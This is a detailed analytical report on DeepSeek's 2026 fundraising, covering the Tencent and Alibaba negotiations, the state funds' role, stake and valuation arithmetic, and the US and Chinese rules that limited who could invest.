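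DeepSeek lacked the money as well as the chips to train a model on the scale of the largest American ones. According to Zhang Yushuo, Liang said the company could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent the entire round on computing. He thought this would take 200,000 Ascend 950s, which would cost $4 billion at Epoch AI's price, or $6 billion with other equipment. The higher figure is about 40 billion of the 50 billion yuan DeepSeek raised. That would leave little for the experiments that precede such a run, and Liang said his estimate did not include research.

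DeepSeek also needs chips to serve customers, but current sales could not justify buying so many. Liang said DeepSeek set its API prices to recover the cost of equipment in about ten months. He did not say whether he meant from revenue or profit. If he meant revenue, the $1 billion in annualised sales that DeepSeek reached in September would pay for about $830 million (5.6 billion yuan) of equipment in that time. Most of a 20-billion-yuan budget would therefore have to go on research and training, or on customers DeepSeek did not yet have.

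DeepSeek most plausibly raised so much to pay for several years of chip purchases. At 20 billion yuan a year, the money from the June round would last two and a half years, most of the period in which Liang expected chips to be scarce. High-Flyer's estimated revenue would have covered only a quarter of that spending. In 2026 DeepSeek probably had more money than it could spend on chips at prices Liang would accept, but without the round it could not have planned to buy on this scale once Huawei had more to sell.

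## The negotiations with Tencent and Alibaba

In the spring of 2026 DeepSeek was short of computing power. Tencent and Alibaba both ran large data centres, and the big internet companies were getting more of Huawei's new chips than DeepSeek was. Tencent, based in Shenzhen, owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business. Alibaba, based in Hangzhou like DeepSeek, owns the shopping site Taobao and a cloud business, which rents out computing power. Both also develop AI models, so a deal with either would make a competitor a part-owner of DeepSeek.

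Liang put off would-be investors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*, which mentions Tencent and Alibaba. He was reportedly reluctant to take money that might stop DeepSeek from giving its models away. By 22 April 2026, both companies were in talks to invest, according to The Information. Tencent became the largest outside investor, with 10 billion yuan. Alibaba apparently did not invest, and accounts of how far its talks went contradict each other.

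### What a stake could add

Tencent and Alibaba could already use DeepSeek's models without owning shares in the company. In February 2025 Alibaba's cloud business added six of them to its platform, as Cao reported in *Alibaba offers more DeepSeek AI models at low prices, denies investment rumours*. That month Tencent began putting DeepSeek into WeChat's search function and offered it in four cloud products, and its shares rose to their highest price since 2021, according to The Standard's *Tencent shares surge as DeepSeek joins WeChat*. V4's licence also let cloud companies use the model without a stake in DeepSeek, so a stake was worth having only for what the published weights did not include.

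An investor with a cloud business could hope to win some of DeepSeek's spending on computing. Suppose a cloud company invests $1.5 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends a third of the money renting the investor's servers. The investor gets $500 million back as sales and keeps all its shares, although it has to pay for running the servers. In *DeepSeek's A-list investors tick three boxes*, a Reuters commentary published on 5 June, Hamlin includes new revenue among Tencent's motives and points to its cloud services for AI. But DeepSeek has mostly used its own machines, and Hamlin notes that it was hiring staff for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Tencent could hope for some rental income while DeepSeek waited for chips, but it could hardly expect a permanent customer on the scale of the example.

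A stake could also bring help from DeepSeek's researchers, or at least early notice of what they were building. This mattered more to Tencent. Its own model, Hunyuan, trailed both DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao in the Chinese market, according to Reuters. Tencent had already hedged in early 2025, when it began testing its own reasoning model alongside DeepSeek's, as Lin (2025) reported in *China's Tencent says its trialling own AI reasoning model alongside DeepSeek*. By 2026 the industry had moved on to agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking a trip, and Hamlin describes Tencent as trying to catch up in adding them to WeChat. Most of China's population uses WeChat, which makes it a good place to offer agents, but they need a strong model.

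Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, as DeepSeek does, and has used that approach "to great effect", according to Bloomberg's *China's DeepSeek close to sealing US$7 bil funding in historic AI deal*. Developers who want a free Chinese model often choose between Qwen and DeepSeek. Investing in DeepSeek would therefore mainly have protected Alibaba in case Qwen fell behind, or given it some influence over a competitor.

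Each company also had reason to worry about the other. Reuters suggested that a closer relationship with DeepSeek could help Tencent keep pace with Alibaba. If Tencent secured early access to new models, Alibaba's cloud customers might move to Tencent to use them, and Tencent faced the same risk if Alibaba secured access first. A company in this position may pay more for a stake than it expects to earn from it, partly to keep its rival out. That could have helped DeepSeek raise its price in April, if both companies were really bidding.

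Tencent and Alibaba already owned stakes in DeepSeek's competitors. Tencent was one of Moonshot's earliest backers, according to *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips* (Deng, 2026). Alibaba disclosed in its annual report for the year to March 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot. Both also held shares in MiniMax, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Claw Times. Backing several labs makes sense for an investor that can't tell which will succeed, but it is less attractive to the labs, because a shareholder that sees one lab's accounts may also be helping to direct another.

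Deng describes DeepSeek as part of a wider shift in Tencent's investments from older internet companies to AI. In July Tencent reduced its long-held stake in the video app Kuaishou, days after backing a $3 billion round for Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-generation business. Tencent could afford to invest in DeepSeek. According to Hamlin, it spent close to $200 billion on stakes in other companies over a decade, though the annual total fell from $37 billion in 2021 to around $11 billion in 2025.

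### Tencent's proposal to buy up to 20%

Tencent had proposed to buy as much as 20% of DeepSeek, Bloomberg reported on 24 April, citing one person familiar with the matter. According to Claw Times' account of the report, DeepSeek was reluctant to give up that much control. Its target valuation at the time was more than $20 billion. If that figure included the new money, the largest stake Tencent proposed would have cost

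0.20 × $20 billion = $4 billion,

about 13 times the $300 million that DeepSeek had first been reported to want. At a pre-money valuation of $20 billion, the cost would have been $5 billion. Even the lower sum is more than a third of what Tencent spent on all its investments in 2025.

DeepSeek meant to sell no more than 3% of its equity, sources told the South China Morning Post, according to Particle.news' *Tencent, Alibaba Said to Eye DeepSeek Stake*. At a $20 billion valuation, 3% would have raised $600 million. Tencent was asking for nearly seven times as much of the company as DeepSeek planned to sell to all investors combined.

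Liang owned nearly 90% of DeepSeek before the round, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高*. If DeepSeek had sold Tencent a 20% stake in new shares, he would have kept his majority, with about 72%. But Tencent would have been an influential shareholder. International accounting rules presume that an investor with 20% of the votes has "significant influence" over a company, which usually means a part in its financial and operating decisions.

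Tencent was also a rival. It had recently hired one of DeepSeek's researchers, Wang Bingxuan, and owned shares in two of DeepSeek's competitors. Other cloud companies might have hesitated to rely on DeepSeek's models if they thought Tencent, as an investor, would see each new one first. None of the reports says which of these concerns mattered most to Liang, but any of them would justify reluctance.

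In June DeepSeek accepted slightly more than $4 billion from outsiders, so the amount of money was probably not its lasting objection. It divided the stake among many investors and gave none of them more than 3%.

A third version of the April talks is hard to reconcile with the others. *DeepSeek Reportedly Initiates $20 Billion Valuation Funding Round* (Leci Zhang, 27 April 2026) reported that Tencent and Alibaba were discussing a joint investment of $1.8 billion at a post-money valuation of $20 billion. That would have given them 9% together, or 4.5% each if split equally. The reported deal could have been a compromise between Tencent's 20% and DeepSeek's 3%, one bidder's idea, or a garbled account of separate talks. Zhang relied on unspecified media reports, and neither Bloomberg's later account nor the final terms suggest that the two rivals acted together.

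### From a fifth of the company to less than 3%

By May the reported figures for Tencent were much lower. Crossing the River gave 6 billion yuan for about 2%, and Reuters and Bloomberg reported 10 billion yuan on 3 June. Bloomberg added that investors had begun that week to sign term sheets, short documents that set out the main terms of an investment before lawyers write the full contract.

Tencent put another 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's second round in the autumn, which raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, according to The Information, as cited in 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*.

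The table treats all the valuations as post-money. The May valuation is the one implied by 6 billion yuan for exactly 2%.

| Reported in 2026 | Investor | Sum | Valuation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Tencent (proposal) | Up to $4 billion | $20 billion | Up to 20% |
| 27 April | Tencent and Alibaba (talks) | $1.8 billion | $20 billion | 9% |
| May | Tencent (considering) | 6 billion yuan ($0.9 billion) | 300 billion yuan ($44 billion) | About 2% |
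| June | Tencent (first round) | 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) | 351 billion yuan ($52 billion) | 2.8% |
| October | Tencent (second round) | 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) | 615.5 billion yuan ($90 billion) | 1.6% |

The rise in DeepSeek's valuation explains most of the fall from 20% to 2.8%. If Tencent had spent the full $4 billion at the June valuation, it would have bought 7.7%. The rest of the fall came from Tencent investing only about 37% of that sum. A 20% stake in June would have cost about 70 billion yuan, or $10.4 billion, which is more than DeepSeek raised from all its investors and almost as much as Tencent invested in all companies in 2025.

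Tencent may have chosen to spend less once the price had more than doubled, or DeepSeek may have limited how much it could buy. It is unclear from the reports which happened, but a limit seems more likely given the make-up of the round. A $4 billion investment would have taken up about 27 billion of the outsiders' 30 billion yuan, leaving only about 3 billion for CATL, the national AI fund and the others Liang wanted or needed to include. Tencent actually invested 10 billion yuan, which was a third of the outside money and twice what CATL put in.

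The increase from 6 billion to 10 billion yuan suggests that Tencent still wanted more at the higher price. But the May figure comes from a single report of what Tencent was considering, so it may have been out of date or wrong.

The first-round terms gave Tencent little of the influence that a 20% stake might have carried. Its shares had no voting rights, and it could not sell them for five years. In return, it received financial information and priority in later rounds, according to another report by The Information, relayed in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek 完成首輪融資 估值衝破500億美元*. None of the reported terms required DeepSeek to rent Tencent's servers or help build agents for WeChat, though the two companies may have an informal understanding.

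Tencent invested again in the second round, reportedly putting in 10 billion yuan. Company registry records published in November support that amount, according to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026). A Tencent subsidiary had supplied 9.57% of the capital of the partnership through which outsiders invested, and 10 billion out of 105.5 billion yuan would be about 9.5%. The second round diluted Tencent's first stake from 2.8% to about 2.4%. With the new shares, Tencent owned roughly 4% of DeepSeek, for which it had paid a total of 20 billion yuan.

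The second round valued DeepSeek at 510 billion yuan before the new money, 45% more than in June, so Tencent's first investment of 10 billion yuan was worth about 14.5 billion on paper. Tencent could not sell at that price because of the lock-up.

It is less clear whether Tencent also obtained the commercial benefits. A person with knowledge of the second round told 杨 that some of the participating internet platforms would cooperate with DeepSeek on business, but did not name them. The same article quotes a source as saying that DeepSeek generally left no room to negotiate when investors asked for better conditions. Large investors may have had more success than small ones, but they had much less bargaining power than Alibaba had when it bought 36% of Moonshot.

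### Whether Alibaba negotiated at all

An earlier rumour of an Alibaba investment circulated on 7 February 2025, when online reports claimed that the company wanted to pay $1 billion for 10% of DeepSeek. Yan Qiao, an Alibaba vice-president, called the rumour false, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies it has made 1 billion investment in DeepSeek* (2025). Alibaba's American shares still rose more than 6% in premarket trading. Such a story could easily spread and move a share price, which is a reason for caution about the 2026 reports.

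Those reports started on 22 April with The Information, which cited four sources. Two days later Bloomberg also reported that Alibaba was in funding discussions, though the terms were unclear. White Whale Lab, a Chinese outlet, then reported that the talks had collapsed. *DeepSeek's Financing Negotiation with Alibaba Falls Through* (2026), an item on the news feed of the cryptocurrency exchange CoinEx, relayed the story on 9 May. According to this account, Alibaba wanted the investment to strengthen its own AI ecosystem, which included building its models into products such as Taobao and the map app Amap, while DeepSeek wanted to remain independent. But people quoted by the Chinese business magazine Caijing said that talks had probably never taken place.

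| Account | Did talks take place? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, 22 April | Yes | Tencent and Alibaba were both discussing an investment |
| Bloomberg, 24 April | Yes | Alibaba's proposed terms were unclear |
| White Whale Lab, by 9 May | Yes | They failed over product integration and control |
| People quoted by Caijing | Probably not | There was nothing to collapse |
| Bloomberg, 3 June | Yes, at an early point | Alibaba ultimately did not invest |

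Most of these accounts could be true if their sources meant different things by "talks". In April, investors were calling anyone who might get them into the round. A person close to the deal told Caijing that everyone wanted to reach DeepSeek but nobody could be certain of a place, according to 聯合新聞網's *路透：DeepSeek擬籌人民幣500億元首輪融資 騰訊、寧德時代傳參投*. Alibaba could have discussed investing with DeepSeek or its representatives without bargaining over a price. One person might reasonably call that being in talks, while another might count only contract negotiations and say there had been none.

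Bloomberg's June account fits this reading best and deserves the most weight. It appeared when the deal was nearly complete, and its other details have held up well. It put the valuation at roughly 350 billion yuan six weeks before the luggage maker's filing implied almost exactly that figure. Bloomberg's sources evidently knew the round well, but the article says only that Alibaba "was said to have been involved". Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

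White Whale Lab's version contradicts Caijing's, because the two companies can't have fallen out over control and products if they never discussed them. Alibaba could already put DeepSeek's published models into Taobao or Amap without asking, so if the two companies did quarrel over integration, Alibaba must have wanted something the weights could not provide, such as its own version of a model, a say in DeepSeek's research plans or exclusive access. Exclusive access would have conflicted directly with Liang's commitment to open models.

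The claim about control is easier to believe. DeepSeek resisted Tencent's request for 20% and later offered most outside investors no votes. An investor that wanted to fold DeepSeek into its own business would have had little reason to accept those terms. But someone who knew only that DeepSeek guarded its independence could have guessed that, so the story's plausibility is weak evidence that the negotiations took place.

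Alibaba is consistently missing from the lists of investors. The business database Qichacha lists ten participants in the first round, including Liang, Tencent, NetEase and JD.com, but not Alibaba, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek獲510億元融資名單出爐*. This list is not conclusive, because it gives a valuation of 400 billion yuan, well above the one implied by the filing, and may be based partly on press reports. The November registry records are better evidence because they list all 31 new partners in the vehicle for the second round, and 杨's account of them does not include Alibaba. Alibaba could still hold a small interest through one of the investment funds on the list, though nothing suggests that it does.

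Alibaba's absence shows only that no deal resulted. It may have asked for too much, refused the terms, lost its place to Tencent or never made a serious offer. The second-round list is slight evidence that Alibaba needed DeepSeek less than others did. Meituan, NetEase, Xiaohongshu and a company linked to the travel site Ctrip all invested, and none of them has a model as prominent as Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's Doubao. ByteDance is also missing from the list.

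## The state funds' bid to lead the round

Like Tencent, a Chinese state fund ended up with much less of DeepSeek than early reports suggested. On 6 May 2026 the Financial Times and Reuters each reported that a state fund might lead the round, but they named different funds. The one that invested in June put in about 1 billion yuan, a tenth as much as Tencent.

The Financial Times named the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the Big Fund), which the government created to build up the chip industry. Reuters named the newer and much smaller National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund). News coverage often treats the two as one because the Big Fund supplied most of the national AI fund's money.

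### The Big Fund

The Big Fund buys shares in Chinese companies that design or manufacture chips, or that make the equipment and materials used to do so. It usually takes a minority stake and, like a private investment fund, can sell it later. Its shareholders are mostly state bodies, so it can back factories that would take too long to pay off for most private investors. It has raised money in three phases, each a separate company.

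| Phase | Year | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | About 139 billion yuan |
| Second | 2019 | About 204 billion yuan |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) |

The third phase raised about as much as the first two combined. The finance ministry is its largest shareholder, with about 17%, and China's six largest state-owned banks together hold about a third. Its mandate is to invest in chip-making equipment and materials, according to the Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks*. The three phases raised roughly $100 billion. The Next Web estimates that they have invested more than $50 billion, so the fund may still have had a lot to spend in 2026.

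The Big Fund helped finance Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced contract chipmaker, and Yangtze Memory Technologies, its leading maker of memory chips. Both companies have succeeded, but twelve years of spending have not closed the gap with foreign rivals. The Financial Times describes Chinese AI processors as at least two generations behind.

The fund has also had serious corruption cases. In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed its investments. The authorities also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that the fund had backed and that defaulted on its debts in 2020. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other offences. The government still raised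 the fund's third and largest phase less than two years after the investigations began.

### The national AI fund

The national AI fund was set up in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, and has 60 billion yuan ($8.8 billion). It is a limited partnership whose founding partners were the Big Fund's third phase and Guozhi Investment, a management company in Shanghai. If the third phase supplied nearly all the money, it committed about a sixth of its own capital to the fund.

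In a limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions and the other partners supply the money. The general partner here is the management company, Guozhi, so it had the formal authority to decide whether to invest in DeepSeek. In practice, a manager with one dominant backer is unlikely to ignore that backer's wishes, and this backer also belongs to the state.

DeepSeek fitted the national AI fund's purpose much better than the Big Fund's. It would have been the first Chinese developer of large language models that the Big Fund had publicly backed, according to the Financial Times.

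### Two reports on the same day

Four people with knowledge of the discussions told the Financial Times that the Big Fund was seeking to lead the round. Reuters, citing one source, reported that the national AI fund was in talks to be "a lead investor", wording that allows for a second. The Big Fund, which Reuters called the national AI fund's "main banker", declined to comment to Reuters.

Both reports could have described the same plan. The Financial Times' sources could have named the Big Fund because most of the money was its own, while Reuters' source named the fund that would sign the contract.

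China's company registry, updated on 14 July, fits this explanation. It lists the national AI fund as a direct shareholder of DeepSeek, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). The only other new shareholder was the partnership through which the remaining outsiders invested. Any interest the Big Fund has through the national AI fund is indirect.

Another possibility is that the Big Fund made a separate bid and later withdrew. At the end of May, Caijing still reported that the fund would lead the round, citing an investor in the negotiations, and a person close to the deal said the list of investors was almost final, according to 聯合新聞網. But that account doesn't mention the national AI fund, so the investor may simply have used the better-known name.

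| Date | Source | Role of the state fund |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Financial Times | Big Fund seeking to lead |
| 6 May | Reuters | National AI fund in talks to be a lead investor |
| 28 May | Caijing, in 聯合新聞網 | Big Fund to lead |
| 3 June | Reuters | National AI fund in final talks to invest |
| 15 June | The Information | National AI fund invested 1 billion yuan |
| 14 July | Company registry | National AI fund holds 0.28% |

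Quartz added to the confusion by opening its article with the national AI fund's talks and then attributing to Reuters the news that the Big Fund had emerged as a potential lead investor. Reuters had described the national AI fund that way, and had credited the Financial Times for the report about the Big Fund. In mid-June TMTPost noted that the Financial Times and The Information had named different funds, and it called the state's route into the deal "murky".

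The third phase of the Big Fund had nearly six times as much capital as the national AI fund, so it could have led a very large round much more easily.

### How common state investment had become

State investors were already active in Chinese AI. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook figures reported by Lazarus. State-backed investors anchored some of the largest rounds, and private Chinese investors joined them. Lazarus's examples include Moore Threads, a Beijing AI chip designer that raised $720 million in February 2025.

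PitchBook counts the deals that state investors join, which is a poor guide to how much they invest. DeepSeek's first round would count as one deal whether the state supplied 2% of the money or all of it. The count would also have risen if the number of AI companies had grown and the state had kept backing the same proportion of them.

Total investment in Chinese AI did not rise in the same way. PitchBook puts it at $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half the 2021 peak of $23.3 billion. But the median deal grew from $4 million in 2020 to $7.4 million in 2026, when the median chip deal was about $30 million. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first round, a thousand times the median AI deal and roughly 70% of a normal year's total. Even without Liang's own money, the round was about two-fifths of that total.

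Few state funds could have led a round of that size. PitchBook analyst Kaidi Gao thought state money was better suited to other sectors. She told Lazarus that the state could not really match Nvidia and the world's other AI giants, but could invest in sectors that were easier to reach, such as chips, computing infrastructure and other hardware. The Big Fund's past investments fit that description, and a bid for DeepSeek would have extended them from hardware to models.

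### What a state investor could offer

The Next Web suggested that a state investor might bring DeepSeek closer to government buyers and state-owned companies. DeepSeek had almost no sales, so even a few large contracts would have made a difference. But those buyers could already download V4 and run it on their own machines without paying, which also kept their data in-house. State connections would help more if DeepSeek had a product to sell these buyers. By June it was expanding its agent teams, and some investors were urging it to find more ways to charge users, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint.

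A state shareholder could also help with official approvals. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to register it with the internet regulator, and a new data centre needs permission to use land and large amounts of electricity. According to AsiaOne, DeepSeek aimed to apply in 2026 to list in Shanghai, which also requires the securities regulator's consent. Officials may treat a company more favourably if a national fund has invested in it, although neither state fund can grant these approvals itself. The benefit is hard to measure, and DeepSeek had run its chatbot for more than a year without a state shareholder.

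It is less clear how a state fund could provide computing power, which DeepSeek needed most. The Big Fund owns minority stakes in chipmakers, but these don't let it decide which of Huawei's customers get chips. The fund could finance more production of the memory whose shortage limited Huawei's output, though new factories take years to build. State-owned telephone companies were better placed to help, because they run large data centres. China Mobile and China Telecom invested in DeepSeek's second round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

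The Big Fund had more to gain from DeepSeek on the technical side. The companies it finances lose customers when software works badly on Chinese chips. Each model DeepSeek adapts to Huawei's Ascend chips makes those chips more useful to anyone who wants to run that model. Caijing reported that DeepSeek's close ties to the domestic chip industry were part of the background to the state's interest, according to etnet.

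V4's support for the Ascend 950PR was for inference, according to the Financial Times. Caijing also took it to mean that training would no longer depend entirely on Nvidia's software, which overstated DeepSeek's progress. A state investor in May was paying partly for the prospect that DeepSeek would later move its training to Chinese chips.

### What it could ask for in return

The Next Web expected a state lead investor to care about content controls, AI safety rules and keeping data in China. Chinese law already imposes such rules on DeepSeek, whoever owns it, so a shareholder would not need to negotiate for them. A state investor could ask for more, for example that DeepSeek prioritize certain customers or stop publishing its best models. The second demand would have met strong resistance. Liang promised investors during the talks that DeepSeek would keep developing open-source technology,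 according to the Wall Street Journal.

An investor can enforce such wishes through shareholder votes or through a seat on the board, which gives it a say in matters such as budgets and senior appointments. A contract can also give it a right to regular financial reports, or a veto over certain decisions however few shares it owns.

Votes alone give a small shareholder little power. Under China's Company Law, a company such as DeepSeek needs two-thirds of the votes to change its charter, raise its registered capital or merge with another company, so an investor needs more than a third to block any of these decisions. At the June valuation, a third of DeepSeek would have cost about 117 billion yuan, almost twice the national AI fund's capital.

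The Chinese state has gained influence over other companies for much less money. In 2021 a state-owned company acquired 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which came with the right to appoint one of its three directors. Such a stake is often called a "golden share" because it carries powers out of proportion to its size. The national AI fund did not have to lead the round to seek similar powers, and the size of its stake cannot show whether it received them.

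### What the national AI fund received

The registry puts the national AI fund's stake at 0.28% of DeepSeek. At the valuation of 350.88 billion yuan implied by the luggage maker's filing, that is worth

0.0028 × 350.88 billion = 0.98 billion yuan.

That nearly matches the 1 billion yuan in press reports. The small difference comes from rounding, since 1 billion yuan would buy 0.285% at that valuation.

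This agreement also helps check the round's valuation. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said DeepSeek was worth about 400 billion yuan after the investment. At that price, 1 billion yuan would have bought a 0.25% stake, so the registry supports the lower valuation.

The national AI fund supplied 2% of the round, or about 3% of the outside money. Several large state-owned banks, including Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China, also hold small indirect interests through the National Green Development Fund, according to 证券时报.

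The national AI fund also received rights that the other outside investors did not. It bought its shares directly from DeepSeek and can vote them, while the others had to invest without votes through a partnership that Liang manages. The Company Law also lets shareholders in this type of company read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and the financial reports, and ask to inspect the accounting books. Investors in the partnership are not shareholders of DeepSeek, so they don't automatically have these rights.

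There is no sign that the fund received more than this. 世界新聞網 reported that investors in the round were not expected to get board seats, but didn't say whether this applied to the national AI fund. None of the reports mentions a veto, though shareholders can agree on one in a private contract, which the registry might not show. A golden share like ByteDance's is therefore possible, but there is no evidence for it.

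Accounts differ on whether the fund is free to sell its stake. TMTPost, relaying foreign reports, and The Paypers, summarising a Reuters article, say the five-year lock-up does not apply to it. The Wall Street Journal reported the lock-up without mentioning an exception. 聯合新聞網 says the lock-up covers all investors, though it also says the national AI fund does not have to invest through the partnership.

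The disagreement probably comes from careless retelling. 世界新聞網 says in nearly the same words as 聯合新聞網 that all investors' stakes are locked up for five years, but two paragraphs later it names the national AI fund as the only exception. 聯合新聞網 seems to have kept the general statement and dropped part of the exception, so the fund is most likely free to sell. However, most of the articles repeat The Information's report, and Reuters could not verify the details independently, so the evidence is weaker than the number of articles suggests.

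The exemption may not matter for long, because the other investors' lock-up ends early if DeepSeek goes ahead with its Shanghai listing. Before the listing, the national AI fund could sell only to a private buyer, and under the Company Law DeepSeek's other shareholders would normally have the right to buy the stake first.

### Why the fund invested so little

The Wall Street Journal's sources said the national AI fund had scaled down its plan to lead the round, but they did not explain why.

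The best available explanation is that Liang wanted to lead the round himself. Two days after the reports about the state funds, The Information reported that he planned to invest the most money. Jiang calls this a decision to lead the round in place of the Big Fund, and a source told Jiang that it would ensure Liang still steered the company.

Liang could not have been a lead investor in the usual sense, because he would have been negotiating the price with his own company. A state fund could have negotiated the terms for the outside investors even if Liang invested more. But a lead investor normally expects some influence in return, such as a board seat or vetoes, and as far as the reports show, Liang gave the other investors no such influence. He therefore had good reason to prefer a round without an outside lead.

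The round's size, which roughly doubled in reports from early May, may also have been a problem. The table compares possible investments with the capital of the national AI fund and the Big Fund's third phase.

| Investment | Billion yuan | Share of national AI fund | Share of Big Fund's third phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount invested | 1 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| As much as CATL | 5 | 8% | 1.5% |
| As much as Tencent | 10 | 17% | 2.9% |
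| As much as Liang | 20 | 33% | 5.8% |

To match Tencent, the national AI fund would have had to put a sixth of its capital into one loss-making company, which is probably too much for a fund meant to support a whole industry. The Big Fund could have afforded it, but its third phase was meant for chip equipment and materials. These limits don't explain why the national AI fund stopped at 1 billion yuan. It could have invested as much as CATL and still had 92% of its capital left.

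The price had also risen sharply, and managers of state money may have to answer for an investment that loses value. The corruption cases at the Big Fund gave them another reason to be careful. Still, this explanation is weak, because other state investors bought shares in October at a much higher price. State-owned investors supplied about 27% of DeepSeek's second round, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

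The national AI fund put only another 1 billion yuan into that round. China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan, so DeepSeek was willing to accept larger sums from the state. The two telephone companies invested through a partnership created for the round. If it worked like the first partnership, they have no votes in DeepSeek, and Liang could take their money without giving up control.

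This makes it more likely that Liang's objection in the spring was to a state investor with votes and a leading role. It is also possible that the national AI fund did not want a large stake once it had secured a direct one. After both rounds, it owned about 0.4% of the company.

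## Who was allowed to invest

No foreign fund appears among the reported investors in DeepSeek's June round. American law restricted what US investors could buy, Chinese regulators were telling AI companies to refuse American money, and DeepSeek accepted only yuan from funds it had approved. DeepSeek's conditions were the strictest because they also excluded money from countries that neither government had restricted.

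### The US outbound investment rule

Since 2 January 2025 the United States has restricted investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. The Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies to American companies, US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone in the United States.

The rules for a US investor buying shares in an AI developer depend mainly on how much computation went into training the developer's models. Up to 10²³ operations, the investor can usually buy shares without telling anyone. Above 10²³, the investor must notify the Treasury but does not need permission. Above 10²⁵, the investment is illegal unless the Treasury grants an exemption. Investing is also illegal, regardless of the amount of computation, if the company intends its AI for military use or mass surveillance.

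DeepSeek's published figures allow an estimate of where it stood. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so V4-Pro's main run took about

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) = 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is 3% below the limit for a ban. The same calculation for V3 gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, well inside the range that requires only a notification. The estimate for V4-Pro leaves out the computation its attention layers use to compare tokens, and all training after the main run. R1's additional training took about 5% as much chip time as V3's. A similar addition would bring V4-Pro to 10.2 × 10²⁴, so it probably crossed the limit, though the margin is too small to be certain.

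An American investor could not have relied on that uncertainty. Under the rule, investors have reason to know whatever they would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and DeepSeek had published the necessary numbers in April. A fine can reach twice the value of the deal, according to the law firm Covington's guide, *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule to Implement Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024). The fine could reach $444 million on an investment of 1.5 billion yuan ($222 million), the minimum DeepSeek eventually set.

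The rule required investors in DeepSeek to report their investments when V3 was its latest model, but V4 brought the company under something close to a ban. Lazarus describes the rule as a ban on backing Chinese AI companies in general.

The rule also covers Americans who invest through someone else. The table shows how the rule would treat several ways of getting a share of DeepSeek.

| What the US person does | If DeepSeek is below 10²⁵ | If DeepSeek is above 10²⁵ |
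|---|---|---|
| Buys DeepSeek shares | Must notify the Treasury | Illegal |
| Joins a foreign fund that is likely to invest in Chinese AI, and the fund buys DeepSeek shares | Must notify the Treasury | Illegal |
| Joins the same fund with $2 million or less, or with a binding promise that its money will not go into such deals | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approves the purchase as an executive of a foreign fund | Allowed | Illegal |
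| Buys Tencent shares on the stock exchange | Allowed | Allowed |

The rule's $2 million exception, as given in the copy on CustomsMobile, is small for this round, in which even the luggage maker Korrun invested about three times as much. Covington concluded that foreign funds with American backers would probably have to exclude those backers or stay out of the restricted deals. Most outsiders had to invest through Liang's partnership, but that didn't avoid the rule, which also covers purchases made through an intermediary.

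Executives can comply with the rule more easily. An American partner in a Chinese investment firm, for example, can do so by taking no part in the negotiations, the paperwork or the decision.

Congress has since given the programme its own statute, the COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The Act had no immediate effect, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the existing ones apply until then, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. Both of DeepSeek's 2026 rounds therefore fell under the original rule.

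In October 2026 the Treasury proposed dropping the computing limits and prohibiting investment in any Chinese company that develops AI, which the proposal calls "super intelligence". The Treasury argues that no single threshold can now identify advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). DeepSeek's V4-Pro illustrates the difficulty, since whether it exceeds the limits depends on how one counts its later training. The proposal would make that calculation unnecessary.

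Few American investors had used the option to invest and notify. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in 21 months across all the sectors the rule covers, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

### Beijing's instruction to refuse American money

An American investor willing to take the legal risk would also have needed the Chinese government's approval. On 24 April 2026, the day DeepSeek released V4, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that Chinese agencies had in the preceding weeks told several private technology companies to reject American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. The agencies included the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency.

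One source said Moonshot had received the instruction, and another named StepFun, a model developer in Shanghai. Regulators had also decided on similar restrictions for ByteDance. They did not want it to approve sales of existing shares to US investors without clearance. Reuters first wrote that regulators had "told" ByteDance this, then corrected the wording to "decided on". According to Lazarus's later account, the agency instructed all three companies, including ByteDance.

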